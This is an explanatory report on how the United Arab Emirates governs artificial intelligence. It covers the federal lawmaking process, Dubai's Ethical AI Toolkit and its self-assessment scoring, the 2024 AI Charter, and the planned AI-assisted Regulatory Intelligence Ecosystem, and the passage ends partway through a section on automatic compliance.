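# AI ethics guidelines, the 2024 AI Charter and AI-assisted lawmaking in the United Arab Emirates

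## Who sets AI policy in the UAE, and how does a rule become law there?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruler. Its authorities have governed artificial intelligence (AI) mostly by publishing principles. In 2019 Smart Dubai (now Digital Dubai), the agency then in charge of the emirate of Dubai's digital programme, issued the Ethical AI Toolkit, which contains principles, guidelines and a self-assessment tool. On 30 July 2024 the federal government launched the UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence (the Charter), which sets out twelve principles for the whole country. On 14 April 2025 the federal Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring AI into lawmaking. Al Khawaldeh (2025) presented this plan as a world first in *UAE to become first country to utilise AI in writing laws*.

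### Federal law, local law and the free zones

Federal law generally applies in all seven emirates (Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain, Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah), and each emirate also makes its own laws. An ordinary "onshore" company in Dubai has to follow both, according to Latham & Watkins' guide *AI in the UAE* (2025). Articles 120 and 121 of the constitution (Constitute Project, *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2009)*, English text) reserve many subjects to the federation, including telecommunications, public health, banking, intellectual property and major civil and criminal legislation. Article 122 leaves everything else to the emirates, and under Article 151 federal law prevails where the two conflict.

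Neither list in the 1971 constitution mentions AI, so authority over it depends on what people use it for. Copyright in a model's output is a federal matter, for instance, while Dubai has its own law on driverless cars. The published AI principles are also split between federal and emirate bodies. Smart Dubai could set expectations only for Dubai, while a federal office issued the Charter.

The UAE's free zones have their own business rules, and many exist simply to attract a trade through special licences and tax benefits. The two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), are a larger exception because they have their own civil and commercial law. Article 121 gives the federation the power to decide how financial free zones are created and how far they are exempt from federal legislation. A bank's AI system may therefore be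 subject to one set of data rules inside the DIFC and a different set a few streets away.

### From proposal to Official Gazette

The fullest official account of the early stages of a federal law is a lecture by the legislative expert Ahmed Al Shehhi, reported in the Ministry of State for Federal National Council Affairs' *Ministry of State for FNC Affairs Hosts Interactive Meeting on Federal Legislations* (2020). Articles 110 and 111 of the constitution govern the later stages. Together, these sources give the following sequence.

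1. The body that wants a law obtains the Cabinet's formal approval to prepare one. A committee of experts, specialists and lawmakers then outlines the problem, in collaboration with local governments.
2. The Technical Committee for Legislations takes charge of the drafting. It examines the law's objectives, the means of carrying it out and the scope of its impact.
3. The Cabinet approves the draft and sends it to the Federal National Council, the federal consultative assembly.
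4. The Council debates the bill and approves, amends or rejects it.
5. The Cabinet submits the bill to the President, who forwards it to the Federal Supreme Council.
6. Once the Supreme Council has sanctioned the bill, the President signs and promulgates it.
7. The government publishes the act in the Official Gazette within two weeks. It takes effect one month after publication unless the act itself sets another date.

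The Supreme Council casts the decisive vote. It consists of the seven rulers or their substitutes, and each emirate has one vote. The UAE Government's *The Federal Supreme Council* describes the council as the country's highest legislative and executive authority.

The Federal National Council can object to an ordinary bill and propose amendments, but it has no veto. Under Article 110, if the Council rejects a bill, or amends it in a way that the President or the Supreme Council will not accept, they may choose to send it back, or the President may promulgate it anyway once the Supreme Council has sanctioned it. The government's guide, *Issuing federal laws and decrees*, sets out the same rule. *Be the voice of the citizen* (2025), a report in The National on the opening of the Council's latest term, credits the Council with the power to "pass, amend and reject federal laws", which is correct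 but incomplete.

The Federal National Council has forty seats. Abu Dhabi and Dubai have eight each, Sharjah and Ras Al Khaimah six each, and the other three emirates four each. The UAE Government's *The Federal National Council* explains that the rulers' courts appoint half of the members, and electoral colleges elect the other half. There is no general election, and each ruler chooses the members of the college in that emirate. Council members may question ministers, and they may debate general subjects unless the Cabinet tells them that a debate would harm the country's highest interests. They may also make recommendations, which the Cabinet can decline if it gives reasons.

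Still, the Council lets outsiders watch part of the lawmaking process. Its sessions are public by default, while the Cabinet deliberates in private. The law firm Bird & Bird notes that public consultations are not standard procedure in the UAE. Outsiders may therefore first hear a bill debated when it reaches the Council, after the main drafting is over. The Regulatory Intelligence Office is part of the General Secretariat of the Cabinet, which oversees the preparation of legislation, so any help that AI gives with a first draft would come before the bill reaches the Council.

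Article 113 also provides a shorter route. When an urgent need for a law arises while the Supreme Council is in recess, the President and the Cabinet may issue a decree-law with the full force of a statute. They must put it before the Supreme Council within a week. If the Supreme Council approves it, the Federal National Council is only notified at its next meeting. Decree-laws are common in the field of AI. The federal instruments on data protection, cybercrime and copyright all take this form, although none of those subjects seems especially urgent.

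Cabinet decisions rank below statutes and decree-laws, and they include the executive regulations that fill in a law's details. The decisions and circulars of individual ministers rank below those. A law can have little effect for years after it is enacted if the Cabinet has not yet issued its regulations.

### Soft law and the binding rules that reach AI

Soft law means published principles or guidance in which an authority sets out what it expects, without legal penalties. The federal Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications Office (the AI Office) issued the Charter and, in December 2022, an AI ethics guide. Both are soft law, as is the Ethical AI Toolkit. A company commits no offence by ignoring these texts, though the same conduct may break another law.

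Soft law can still have effects. Latham & Watkins observes that a 2023 government guide to generative AI in the media influences policymaking, regulators' focus and public procurement, though it imposes no legal obligations. The firm also writes that the UAE's policy on its international stance on AI makes adherence to such standards an enforcement priority. This is hard to interpret, since the firm describes the Charter as non-binding and identifies no penalty for departing from it.

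The UAE has no general AI statute. The law firm Bird & Bird lists neither an enacted law nor a proposed one, and in May 2026 a guide by the law firm CMS, *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*, listed forthcoming legislation as "Not at present". Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) likewise finds no standalone regime for company directors' liability for AI. In August 2026 Amr Bayoumi (2026), in *لحماية البيانات.. لجنة برلمانية توصي بإطار وطني موحد للحوكمة الرقمية*, reported that a UAE parliamentary committee had found no clear national framework for the use of AI tools in official statistics and saw this as a possible risk to data security.

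What does bind developers and users of AI is a collection of laws, most of them written for other purposes:

- **Personal data.** Federal Decree-Law 45 of 2021 requires lawful processing of personal data, including data that passes through an AI system.
- **False information and hacking.** Federal Decree-Law 34 of 2021, on rumours and cybercrime, covers AI along with other information systems, in Latham & Watkins' reading.
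- **Copyright.** Federal Decree-Law 38 of 2021 governs the use of other people's works, and so bears on training data.
- **Harm.** The Civil Transactions Law, since 2025 Federal Decree-Law 25 of that year, supplies general rules that can apply to damage involving AI.
- **Experiments.** Federal Decree-Law 25 of 2018 is unusual in naming AI outright: under its first article, in the text that UAE Legislation (2018), the government's law portal, provides, the Cabinet may grant a temporary licence to an innovative AI project that no existing law covers.
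- **Driverless cars.** Dubai's Law 9 of 2023 bars autonomous vehicles from the emirate's roads, free zones included, unless the Roads and Transport Authority has licensed them.
- **Autonomous systems in the DIFC.** The DIFC has amended its data protection regulations to cover personal data that companies process through AI, with duties of disclosure and protection.

ADGM also regulates AI through its data protection law, according to White & Case's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI rules around the world.

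A law in the UAE can be enacted years before it is fully put into practice, and federal data protection is the clearest example. In June 2026 the Cabinet had still not issued the implementing regulations for the 2021 decree-law, according to the law firm guide Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). Those regulations are meant to cover basic matters, including the legal grounds for processing data, transfers abroad and the reporting of breaches. The government had also not clearly designated anyone to supervise private companies. The data protection commissioners of the two financial districts, the DIFC and ADGM, already issue decisions and impose sanctions, so for now a company is more likely to encounter an active data regulator there than in the rest of the country.

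### The officials

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum is Vice President and Prime Minister of the UAE and Ruler of Dubai. As Prime Minister, he heads the Cabinet that prepares bills, and as Ruler of Dubai, he holds one of the seven votes in the Supreme Council that sanctions them. A Dubai agency also issued the 2019 principles.

Omar Sultan Al Olama became the world's first minister for AI in 2017 and has held the portfolio since (The National, *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create faster and smarter government*, 2026). His full title is Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications, and the AI Office worked under him. In October 2017, the government launched its national AI strategy, which aims to make the country a world leader in AI by 2031 and to add 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) in economic growth. The strategy is a programme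 for adopting AI in health care, transport, education and government services. The Charter's principles came later, to support the strategy.

The lawmaking plan belongs to a different part of government. Maryam bint Ahmed Al Hammadi, Secretary-General of the Cabinet, runs the General Secretariat, which includes the Regulatory Intelligence Office. In Dubai, the senior figures at Smart Dubai in 2019 were Aisha bint Butti bin Bishr, its director general, and Younus Al Nasser, who led its data arm.

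Abu Dhabi passed a law in January 2024 creating its own Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which oversees AI projects, research and investment in the emirate. At federal level, Latham & Watkins also lists the UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain, which dates from February 2018 and advises on ethical and governance standards.

### The Federal Authority for AI and Data

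On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced a new body to take over and combine the functions of the AI Office, the UAE Data Office and the digital government sector of the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority. Its Arabic name translates as the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, but the government's English announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, omits "Federal". The Authority reports directly to the Cabinet, and Al Olama chairs it.

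The President founded the Data Office by Federal Decree-Law 44 of 2021 (UAE Legislation, 2021), but Morgan Lewis reports that it never became fully operational before the merger. This partly explains why the data protection law has had no effective supervisor.

Accounts differ on the Authority's role in legislation. Ata (2026), in *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*, lists "developing legislation" among its responsibilities, but the official English text uses "proposing", as does the Arabic list of functions in the newspaper Al Bayan (2026). The difference matters because an AI law proposed by the Authority would still need approval from the Cabinet, the President and the Supreme Council. Given its mandate, the Authority is the obvious body to propose one.

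The Authority's other powers mainly concern the government itself. It is to lead the AI strategy, manage government data, run national data platforms, set standards for data and AI, and ensure that federal bodies comply with them. Nothing in the published list lets it fine a private company. Morgan Lewis expects it to finish the data protection regulations and enforce them, which would change its role considerably, but the firm is describing what the market hopes for, not something in the announcement.

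The Authority's legal basis is also unclear. The June announcements cite no founding decree. By early December 2026, neither a decree nor any standard or guideline in the Authority's name was easy to find, though either may exist. One would certainly expect a decree, since the Data Office was established by decree and a comparable body, the Federal Authority for Ambulance and Civil Defense, has a decree-law published on UAE Legislation that grants it legal personality and regulatory powers and names the bodies it replaces.

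## What do Dubai's AI principles and the 2024 Charter ask for, and does anyone check?

Dubai published its AI principles five and a half years before the federal government launched the Charter, and they are far more detailed. Neither text provides for outside inspection, but Dubai gave organisations a tool for scoring their own AI systems, and two large public bodies have since written it into their internal rules.

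### Dubai's principles and guidelines

Smart Dubai launched the Ethical AI Toolkit on 8 January 2019. Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics* lists its users as government bodies that buy or build AI, companies that supply it, and individuals interested in the subject. The principles fall into four groups, which *Case study of the U4SSC Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities* (Song, 2023) sets out in full. Song works for Digital Dubai and wrote the study for a United Nations initiative on smart cities.

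- Ethics: AI systems should be fair, accountable, transparent and as explainable as the technology allows.
- Security: they should be safe, secure and controllable by humans, and should not be able to hurt, destroy or deceive people autonomously.
- Humanity: they should have human values and benefit society, and there should be a plan for a future in which they become increasingly intelligent.
- Inclusiveness: governance should be a global effort, everyone should share the benefits, and AI systems should promote freedom and dignity and respect privacy.

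Only the ethics group comes with guidelines. The other three groups contain only statements of principle. These include the principle about planning for more intelligent systems, which is unusual in a city's policy.

The federal AI Office later wrote its own guidelines, using Dubai's as a reference. The UAE Government's *AI Ethics* (2022) keeps Dubai's four ethics headings and adds several more. Fairness includes checking whether the data represent the people affected. Under accountability, those who design, develop and deploy a system are responsible for its outcomes, never the system itself, and people should be able to challenge significant decisions. Transparency covers telling people when AI has made such a decision about them and keeping records that can be used to trace a failure. Explainability is the weakest of the four, since operators need only "consider" giving people the reasons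 for a particular decision.

Aisha bint Butti bin Bishr, then Smart Dubai's director general, explained the choice of guidance over law at the launch by saying that the field was "not yet mature enough to devise fixed rules to govern it". According to the Government of Dubai Media Office (2019), the agency also worried that each company was settling ethical questions in its own way, and that some might hold back research because they could not predict what the government would do. The announcement lists seven government bodies that the agency consulted, including the health, transport and electricity authorities, and five companies: Microsoft, IBM, Google, Etisalat and PwC. It mentions no consumer or patient group.

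A year later, Younus Al Nasser, the head of Smart Dubai's data arm, said he hoped governments would eventually use the guidelines as a blueprint for AI laws.

### How the self-assessment works

The self-assessment tool is a questionnaire that a team can fill in at any stage, from the first idea to the maintenance of a running system. Smart Dubai's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool* gives the procedure:

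1. The team describes its system and classifies the decisions involved as non-significant, significant or critical. In the federal guidelines, a significant decision is one that could seriously affect at least one person, or that affects society when added to many others like it. A critical decision has a very large impact on an individual or especially high stakes, such as a criminal verdict that could bring a life sentence.
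2. The class of decision determines which guidelines apply. The team works through them in four parts: fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability.
3. For each guideline the team grades its own performance as "Full", "Partial", "None" or "Not applicable". The last answer requires an explanation.
4. The team ticks the measures it has taken to reduce the risk and answers questions about them. These entries do not necessarily determine the grade, which remains the team's own judgement.
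5. A results page shows an overall percentage and marks important gaps in red.

Guidelines phrased with "should" carry more weight than those phrased with "should consider". In the scoring notes that Smart Dubai published with the tool, "Full" earns 1 point, "Partial" 0.7, and both "None" and "Not applicable" earn 0. The tool multiplies each guideline's points (p) by its weight (w), adds up the results and divides by the highest total possible:

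score = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Smart Dubai calls a score above 70% "decent" and a score from 50% to 70% moderate. A team that scores below 50% should do more before taking the project forward. A red alert appears if a team has taken no measures on a "should" guideline that applies to its type of decision.

This scoring is generous, because a team that answers "Partial" to everything scores exactly 70%, whatever the weights, and a single "Full" then lifts it into the top band. If the tool follows the notes as written, a team that honestly marks a guideline "Not applicable" loses as many points as a team that ignores it. Smart Dubai warns that even a score of 100% means only that a system meets a minimal set of guidelines, not that it is fully ethical.

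According to the tool's introduction, the guidelines are "recommended instead of compulsory", and the self-assessment "will not be audited, checked or regulated during this time". The same page has a disclaimer in the name of the Digital Dubai Office, so the agency kept the statement about audits after it changed its name.

### A worked example: the emergency-room detector

Smart Dubai says the systems it assessed include a Dubai Health Authority project to detect and measure deterioration in emergency-room patients. The announcement doesn't give the project's answers or score, so everything in the following example except the system's purpose is illustrative. The example uses only five guidelines, in the federal wording, and assumes a weight of 2 for "should" and 1 for "should consider".

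A team would probably classify the decisions as critical, because a missed deterioration could kill someone. It might then answer as follows.

| Guideline, shortened | Weight | Invented answer | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the data for bias and inaccuracy | 2 | Full | 2.0 |
| Use external auditing for critical decisions | 2 | None | 0.0 |
| Tell people when AI has made a significant decision about them | 2 | Partial | 1.4 |
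| Consider making key factors in each decision traceable | 1 | Full | 1.0 |
| Consider giving people access to the reasoning | 1 | Partial | 0.7 |

The total is 5.1 out of 8, or 64%, which is moderate, and the missing audit triggers an alert. If the team arranges a limited external review, it can change the audit answer to "Partial" and raise the score to 81% without anyone outside the team having to agree that the review deserved the higher grade.

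The alert is more useful here than the percentage, because it identifies a particular omission that the percentage doesn't show. The guidelines recommend external audits for critical systems, but the tool that measures compliance with them has no external audit.

An AI system used in a hospital may still face an outside check under health regulation, which does not depend on the toolkit. Latham & Watkins describes a Dubai Health Authority policy that requires medical AI to undergo independent validation and risk assessment, and to support clinical decisions without replacing the clinician's role in them.

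### Who has used the toolkit

Smart Dubai (2020) reported that organisations had applied the tool to 18 use cases in its first year. Fifteen belonged to the Roads and Transport Authority (RTA), the first government body to adopt the toolkit, which it made compulsory for all its AI systems. The other three came from Smart Dubai's own AI Lab, working with partner agencies: the emergency-room detector, a school finder for the education authority, and a "risk engine" for customs declarations. Over the same period the guidelines' web pages received 17,178 visits.

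The Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) later assessed 13 use cases, which scored 89.95% on average, according to the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) Adopts Smart Dubai's Ethical AI Toolkit*. DEWA set a minimum score for a project to count as successful, and projects that score below it get a closer inspection. The announcement does not give the minimum.

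These two authorities show that an organisation can make voluntary guidance mandatory for its own staff. RTA engineers must follow the toolkit, which is optional for private companies in Dubai.

The figures are weak evidence of anything beyond that. Web page visits do not count as assessments, and 18 assessments is a small number for a city where, by Song's account, the public and private sectors had already seen hundreds of AI use cases. All 18 came from government bodies. Smart Dubai said the tool had revealed previously unnoticed ethical gaps in the RTA's projects. This is the most encouraging finding in the announcement, but Smart Dubai did not describe the gaps or say whether anyone had closed them. RTA staff reported only that the tool had taught them more about transparency and accountability in AI systems.

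DEWA's average is also hard to interpret. A team could reach about 90% by answering "Full" on two-thirds of the weighted guidelines and "Partial" on the rest. Several of DEWA's projects, such as forecasting solar output and controlling gas turbines, make few direct decisions about individuals, so a high score would be little evidence of how the tool performs on a customs search or a medical alarm. Because DEWA graded itself, an outsider cannot tell whether the average reflects good practice or lenient marking.

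Song's 2023 study repeats the 2020 figures and, without a newer count, concludes that adoption across sectors had been efficient and effective. Song also describes the tool as a measure of "AI readiness", including data and technical readiness, which does not match the tool's four ethical parts.

### The federal guidelines and Dubai's later work

The AI Office issued its guidelines in December 2022. They keep Dubai's four ethics headings and add four principles: AI should be robust, safe and secure; human-centred; sustainable and environmentally friendly; and privacy-preserving. They give detailed guidance on subjects that Dubai had covered only as principles. For example, operators should prepare a fallback plan for failures, systems should "nudge" people's behaviour only with explicit consent, and humans should make decisions about lethal force.

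The federal text is non-binding and applies only to AI that makes or informs significant decisions, but some passages resemble the outline of a regulation. It says operators should give people an easy way to challenge a significant decision and tell them it exists. If a critical decision is of civic interest, the operator should consider publishing the audit results. The UAE AI Office cautions that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes", but it also offers a tick-box tool, the *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool*. The tool reproduces Dubai's wording almost exactly, including the statement that nobody will audit the results.

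In 2022 the AI Office was also developing procurement guidelines and a "UAI" seal of approval for safe, verified AI. Dubai now has a related scheme, the Dubai AI Seal. CMS describes it as a verification system for AI suppliers, meant to protect buyers from irrelevant vendors and "AI-washing", or overstating a product's use of AI. On that description, the seal is meant mainly to show that a business is a credible AI supplier, not that its systems treat people fairly.

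Digital Dubai has acknowledged that self-assessment is not enough. After a 2021 meeting of its AI Ethics Board, the agency published *An Update on Our Next Steps Towards Safe and Fair AI*. In it, the agency called audits "integral" to the digital economy and announced a training course and three trials of AI assurance, meaning methods third parties can use to verify how a system performs. This was the clearest official answer to the problem of unchecked self-assessment scores. Song's later list of the city's AI policy instruments includes a 2022 framework on synthetic data but no assurance scheme.

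Dubai's more recent documents mostly concern the government's own use of AI. In April 2025, Digital Dubai and the Dubai Future Foundation presented an AI Policy for Government Entities, according to the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025). The Government of Dubai describes the policy as a unified governance framework for all departments, with explainability and human-centricity among its principles. A later white paper, which the Media Office announced in *Digital Dubai launches AI Integration Matrix Framework to accelerate AI adoption*, is meant to help departments coordinate their adoption of AI. Both documents add to the 2019 toolkit without revising it. Individual agencies have also begun to cite ethics guidelines in their own management rules. Dubai Culture's *ISO 42001 AI policy*, for example, commits that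 authority to following them alongside an international standard for managing AI.

### What the Charter contains

The UAE Government's *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out twelve principles over three pages, in one to three sentences each. They overlap a good deal and are easier to follow in groups.

The Charter's principles on safety, algorithmic bias and data privacy concern harm to people. The Charter calls for all AI systems to meet "the highest safety standards" but doesn't identify any. It also says the country "encourages modifying or removing systems that pose risks". The bias principle aims for a fair environment without exclusion or discrimination. The privacy principle calls data essential for AI development and privacy "a top priority", but offers no method for deciding between them when they conflict.

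Under the Charter's principles of transparency, human oversight, and governance and accountability, people should be able to understand how AI systems reach decisions, and human judgement has "irreplaceable value" in correcting errors and bias. The principles don't specify which decisions need a human or who is responsible for mistakes.

Three more principles, on human commitment, peaceful coexistence with AI and stronger human-machine ties, put human well-being first. A system that satisfied one of them would probably satisfy the other two.

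The principles on technological excellence and AI awareness set goals for the country. The first is that AI should be "a beacon of innovation" and help the UAE lead the world, and the second is that every part of society should have access to AI's benefits. The last principle, commitment to treaties and applicable laws, is the only one that refers to binding obligations, which would apply even without it.

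The Charter's introduction calls it a "guiding framework" to protect the rights of the UAE community, but no clause identifies who has to follow it. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AI Office Charter for Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as covering every sector that develops or adopts AI. The Charter never uses the words "must" or "shall". Most of its sentences state what the UAE aims for, values or encourages, so they describe a national position more than they instruct companies. The Charter sets no deadlines, reporting duties or penalties and names no regulator. It therefore cannot ensure "compliance with the highest standards of safety and privacy", although Sheikh Mohammed said it does when he announced the Cabinet's approval in remarks published by the Government of Dubai.

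Latham & Watkins and CMS date the Charter to June 2024, when it was approved, but the document itself is marked July, when it was published. The Cabinet approved an "Ethical Charter" on 10 June, according to the Government of Dubai Media Office, and the AI Office launched the text on 30 July. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches AI Charter* also connects the July launch to the June approval.

Two years later the wording had not changed. The UAE Government's web page on the Charter is dated 30 June 2026, two weeks after the announcement of the Federal Authority for AI and Data. It adds objectives and expected outcomes. The outcomes include more investment, better public services and a higher place in global rankings. They do not include a reduction in harmful or discriminatory AI, and there are no indicators for measuring progress.

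The UAE government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024), a foreign-policy document that calls itself an extension of the Charter, supports "checkpoints within AI tools" that would let governments verify compliance with ethical standards and deal with violations. It creates no checkpoints inside the UAE, but it may be the basis for Latham & Watkins' puzzling remark that adherence is an enforcement priority.

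The toolkit and the Charter therefore differ most in their practical use to developers. With the toolkit, a Dubai developer can look up which guidelines apply to a medical system, see examples of precautions and get a rough score. The Charter calls for safety and oversight but gives developers no way to tell whether a particular design is good enough.

### How lawyers and researchers have responded

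Commercial lawyers have advised clients to take the Charter seriously. Zil Rehman of Pinsent Masons said in *UAE launches AI charter with focus on human wellbeing* that businesses would need to work out how the principles apply to them and "give effect to the recent guidance". Rehman added that the Charter does not explain enforcement or penalties, and expected developments on this "in the foreseeable future". In May 2026, nearly two years later, the law firm CMS still knew of no forthcoming AI legislation. The advice is sensible for a company that sells to the government or needs its licences, since officials may favour suppliers who follow official principles. It is less clear how a company would apply a principle such as "peaceful coexistence" to routine work like accounting.

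Ashurst's *UAE* describes the country's reliance on non-binding guidelines as a way to keep regulation flexible and attract foreign investment. That is a fair account of the policy's purpose, and it explains why the government might not rush to add penalties.

In *A new charter for artificial intelligence in the United Arab Emirates*, Ashraf Keshk, a senior research fellow at the Bahraini think tank Derasat, interprets the principles as a balance between benefiting from AI and keeping society secure. Keshk expects them to reinforce the UAE's use of AI in policing and defence, and urges the Gulf states to write a joint charter, partly because the European Union now has a binding AI law. The Charter does not mention military or police uses, so Keshk's expectation rests on the UAE's wider record. Unlike the European law, a joint charter on the same model would not bind companies.

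Academics have commented little on either text. Ahmed Al-Durra, a professor at Khalifa University in the UAE, welcomed the Charter in Aletihad's *Responsible innovation at heart of UAE's AI Charter, says academic expert* (2024). It is hard to find independent academic studies from 2025 or 2026 that test whether either text has changed how organisations build or use AI.

The most basic objection to principles like these is that they are too broad to mean anything, and that governments would do better to train public servants to use good judgement when they work with AI. Andrew Collinge, an adviser to Smart Dubai, raised this objection in an article soon after the toolkit's launch. "We do not necessarily disagree with this point of view," he wrote, and he wondered whether the agency would still be concentrating on the toolkit in three years. He argued that publishing it signalled the importance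 of ethics to the wider adoption of AI, and that feedback from users of the self-assessment tool would help Smart Dubai improve its support.

The objection is stronger against the Charter, which has no guidelines or tool that could produce such feedback. Collinge's defence of the toolkit depends on what Smart Dubai learned from those early assessments. The agency published scores and totals, but no account of developers changing or abandoning a system as a result.

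## How is AI meant to help write UAE laws, and how much of the system exists?

On 14 April 2025 the Cabinet approved the Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem, a planned system of linked legal data and AI tools. It also created the Regulatory Intelligence Office, within the General Secretariat of the Cabinet, to design and run the system. Nineteen months later the Office had a director and a published plan, but the system was still in development.

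### What the Cabinet approved, and why

Most of the plan depends on data. The Office is to build the country's largest legislative database, covering both federal and emirate laws, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. It is also to link the database to court rulings, government procedures and public services, so an official could trace a rule from the statute to the judgments that interpret it and the services that apply it. Sheikh Mohammed said the system would track the daily effect of laws on people and the economy and "regularly suggest updates to our legislation". It would also follow new laws abroad, with help from foreign research centres, and assess which might suit the UAE.

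Emirate law matters here because a federal ministry may not notice that a new federal rule contradicts a local one. The Office has to work with local authorities to collect it, and the Cabinet did not announce that the emirates must supply it.

The General Secretariat explained its reasons for the system at a May 2025 briefing for more than 120 federal and local officials. According to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025), it said that the number of regulations had increased significantly and that some were redundant or overlapping, which made them very hard to monitor and update. It also wanted legislators to anticipate social and technological change instead of reacting to it. A few days earlier, Maryam Al Hammadi, the Secretary-General of the Cabinet, had told a financial conference that the system should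 help decide what to regulate and "most importantly when to de-regulate" (Khaleej Times, 2025).

These problems are familiar in any country with a large body of law, so the diagnosis is plausible. But the Secretariat gave no count of regulations or overlaps, so it's hard to judge how serious they are in the UAE.

### The design in the white paper

The government launched a white paper with a fuller design at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The General Secretariat produced it with Presight, an Abu Dhabi data analytics company majority-owned by the AI group G42, and the professional services firm PwC. Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper* lists four authors, who are Office director Asma Al Nabouda, Presight's chief technology officer and two PwC staff. Both companies have a commercial interest in the idea. PwC's page *Designing AI-Enabled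 Regulation for the Governments of the Future* promotes the paper to other governments as a "scalable reference point" and also advertises PwC's legal technology service.

The main technical idea is the Unified Regulatory Digital Twin. In engineering, a digital twin is a software model of a physical object, such as a jet engine, that sensors keep up to date. The white paper applies the idea to law and describes "a real-time, virtual mirror of the UAE's entire regulatory system" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*). The twin would include the law of the DIFC and ADGM as well as onshore law.

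The system needs laws to be machine-readable. A lawyer can work from a scanned statute, but software also needs labels showing which sentences create duties, whom they bind, which definitions apply and which later laws amended them. With that information, a user could ask which rules apply to a given situation, or how a proposed law would interact with existing ones. The software could also search thousands of texts for "gaps, conflicts and redundancies".

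A model of how the law operates is much harder to build than a database of its text. Sensors can measure the temperature in a jet engine directly, but analysts have to use complaints, prosecutions and other incomplete records to infer whether a law has deterred fraud.

The white paper calls its framework for human control Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop. Under it, AI assists legislators, and authorised humans make the decision at every critical point, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). Al Hammadi said at Davos that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). The framework goes further than the Charter's general principle of human oversight because it applies to a particular process. Still, its strength depends on which points count as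 critical, and the government's summary doesn't list them. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, takes the framework to suggest kill switches, audit trails and reviews of ethics and risk. She is inferring what the government has in mind rather than describing features that anyone has built.

New uses of AI would go through a separate process, the Regulatory Intelligence Innovation Loop. Someone proposes a use, the responsible officials evaluate it, and it goes through a pilot before the government deploys it. A ministry that wanted AI to summarise court rulings, for example, would have to take the idea through all four steps. The order is sensible, but the summary doesn't specify which officials evaluate a proposal or whether the public will see the pilot results.

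According to Pinsent Masons, the white paper also puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law". If an AI tool drafts a law in two weeks but the draft contradicts an emirate's law, officials should resolve the contradiction before they proceed. But the government has announced a numerical target for speed and none for coherence, such as a number of contradictions to remove, so officials under pressure to show results would find it easier to demonstrate faster lawmaking than clearer laws.

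### An invented amendment, from gap to monitoring

Suppose a federal law requires shops to display a notice when a manufacturer recalls a dangerous product. Parliamentary drafters wrote it with physical shops in mind, so it doesn't apply to businesses that sell only online. The law and the amendment are invented, but the stages follow the government's published descriptions.

| Stage | What AI would do | What people would decide | What the official summaries leave open |
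|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Flag that online sellers have no duty to tell buyers about recalls | Whether the omission is a mistake, and whether to seek a new law | What triggers a flag, and who sees it |
| Drafting | Propose wording that extends the duty to online sellers | The limits of the draft, and then its wording | Which model writes it, and whether reviewers can tell which words came from AI |
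| Simulation | Estimate how many buyers the notices would reach and what sellers would pay | Whether the benefit justifies the cost | The data, the assumptions and the margin of error |
| Review and enactment | Supply analysis to the reviewers | Whether to approve, amend or reject the bill | Whether Federal National Council members receive the simulation |
| Monitoring | Compare notices sent and products returned with agreed measures | Whether to leave the law alone, issue guidance or amend it again | Who chooses the measures |

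The government has explicitly reserved only some of these decisions for people. The General Secretariat said in May 2025 that human legislators would approve and issue regulations, and Al Hammadi said in November 2026 that specialists would review proposed drafts. The other human decisions in the table follow from the general promise about critical points or from the constitutional steps required for any bill.

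Simulation is probably the most difficult stage. A language model can draft a recall clause by imitating thousands of similar clauses, and a lawyer can check the result by reading it. Predicting the clause's effect requires knowing how sellers and buyers will behave under a rule that doesn't exist yet. Some sellers might send the recall notices by email, where buyers would ignore them. A forecast based on past behaviour could miss this, and reviewers could not detect the mistake by reading the draft.

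The General Secretariat plans to run simulations before it issues a regulation, which could mean after most of the drafting. In an article for the law firm BSA, Hashem Al Ahdal places impact modelling at the beginning, alongside comparative research and the first draft. That order seems better, because officials could more easily drop a weak idea before a ministry had committed to a text.

Under the white paper, according to Pinsent Masons, feedback from the monitoring stage is meant to help policymakers choose between "targeted guidance" and "local adjustments" to existing legislation. Guidance on how to word a recall notice would need no new law. An adjustment requiring more sellers to send notices would change their legal duties. If those duties were in a statute, the adjustment would normally have to go through the full legislative process again.

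### Automatic compliance

The plan extends beyond drafting to enforcement. At the May 2025 briefing, the General Secretariat said it would connect the system directly to government databases so that it could monitor and immediately enforce laws and "automatically achieve legislative compliance". Al Hammadi also listed "real-time enforcement" among the system's aims, according to Khaleej Times.

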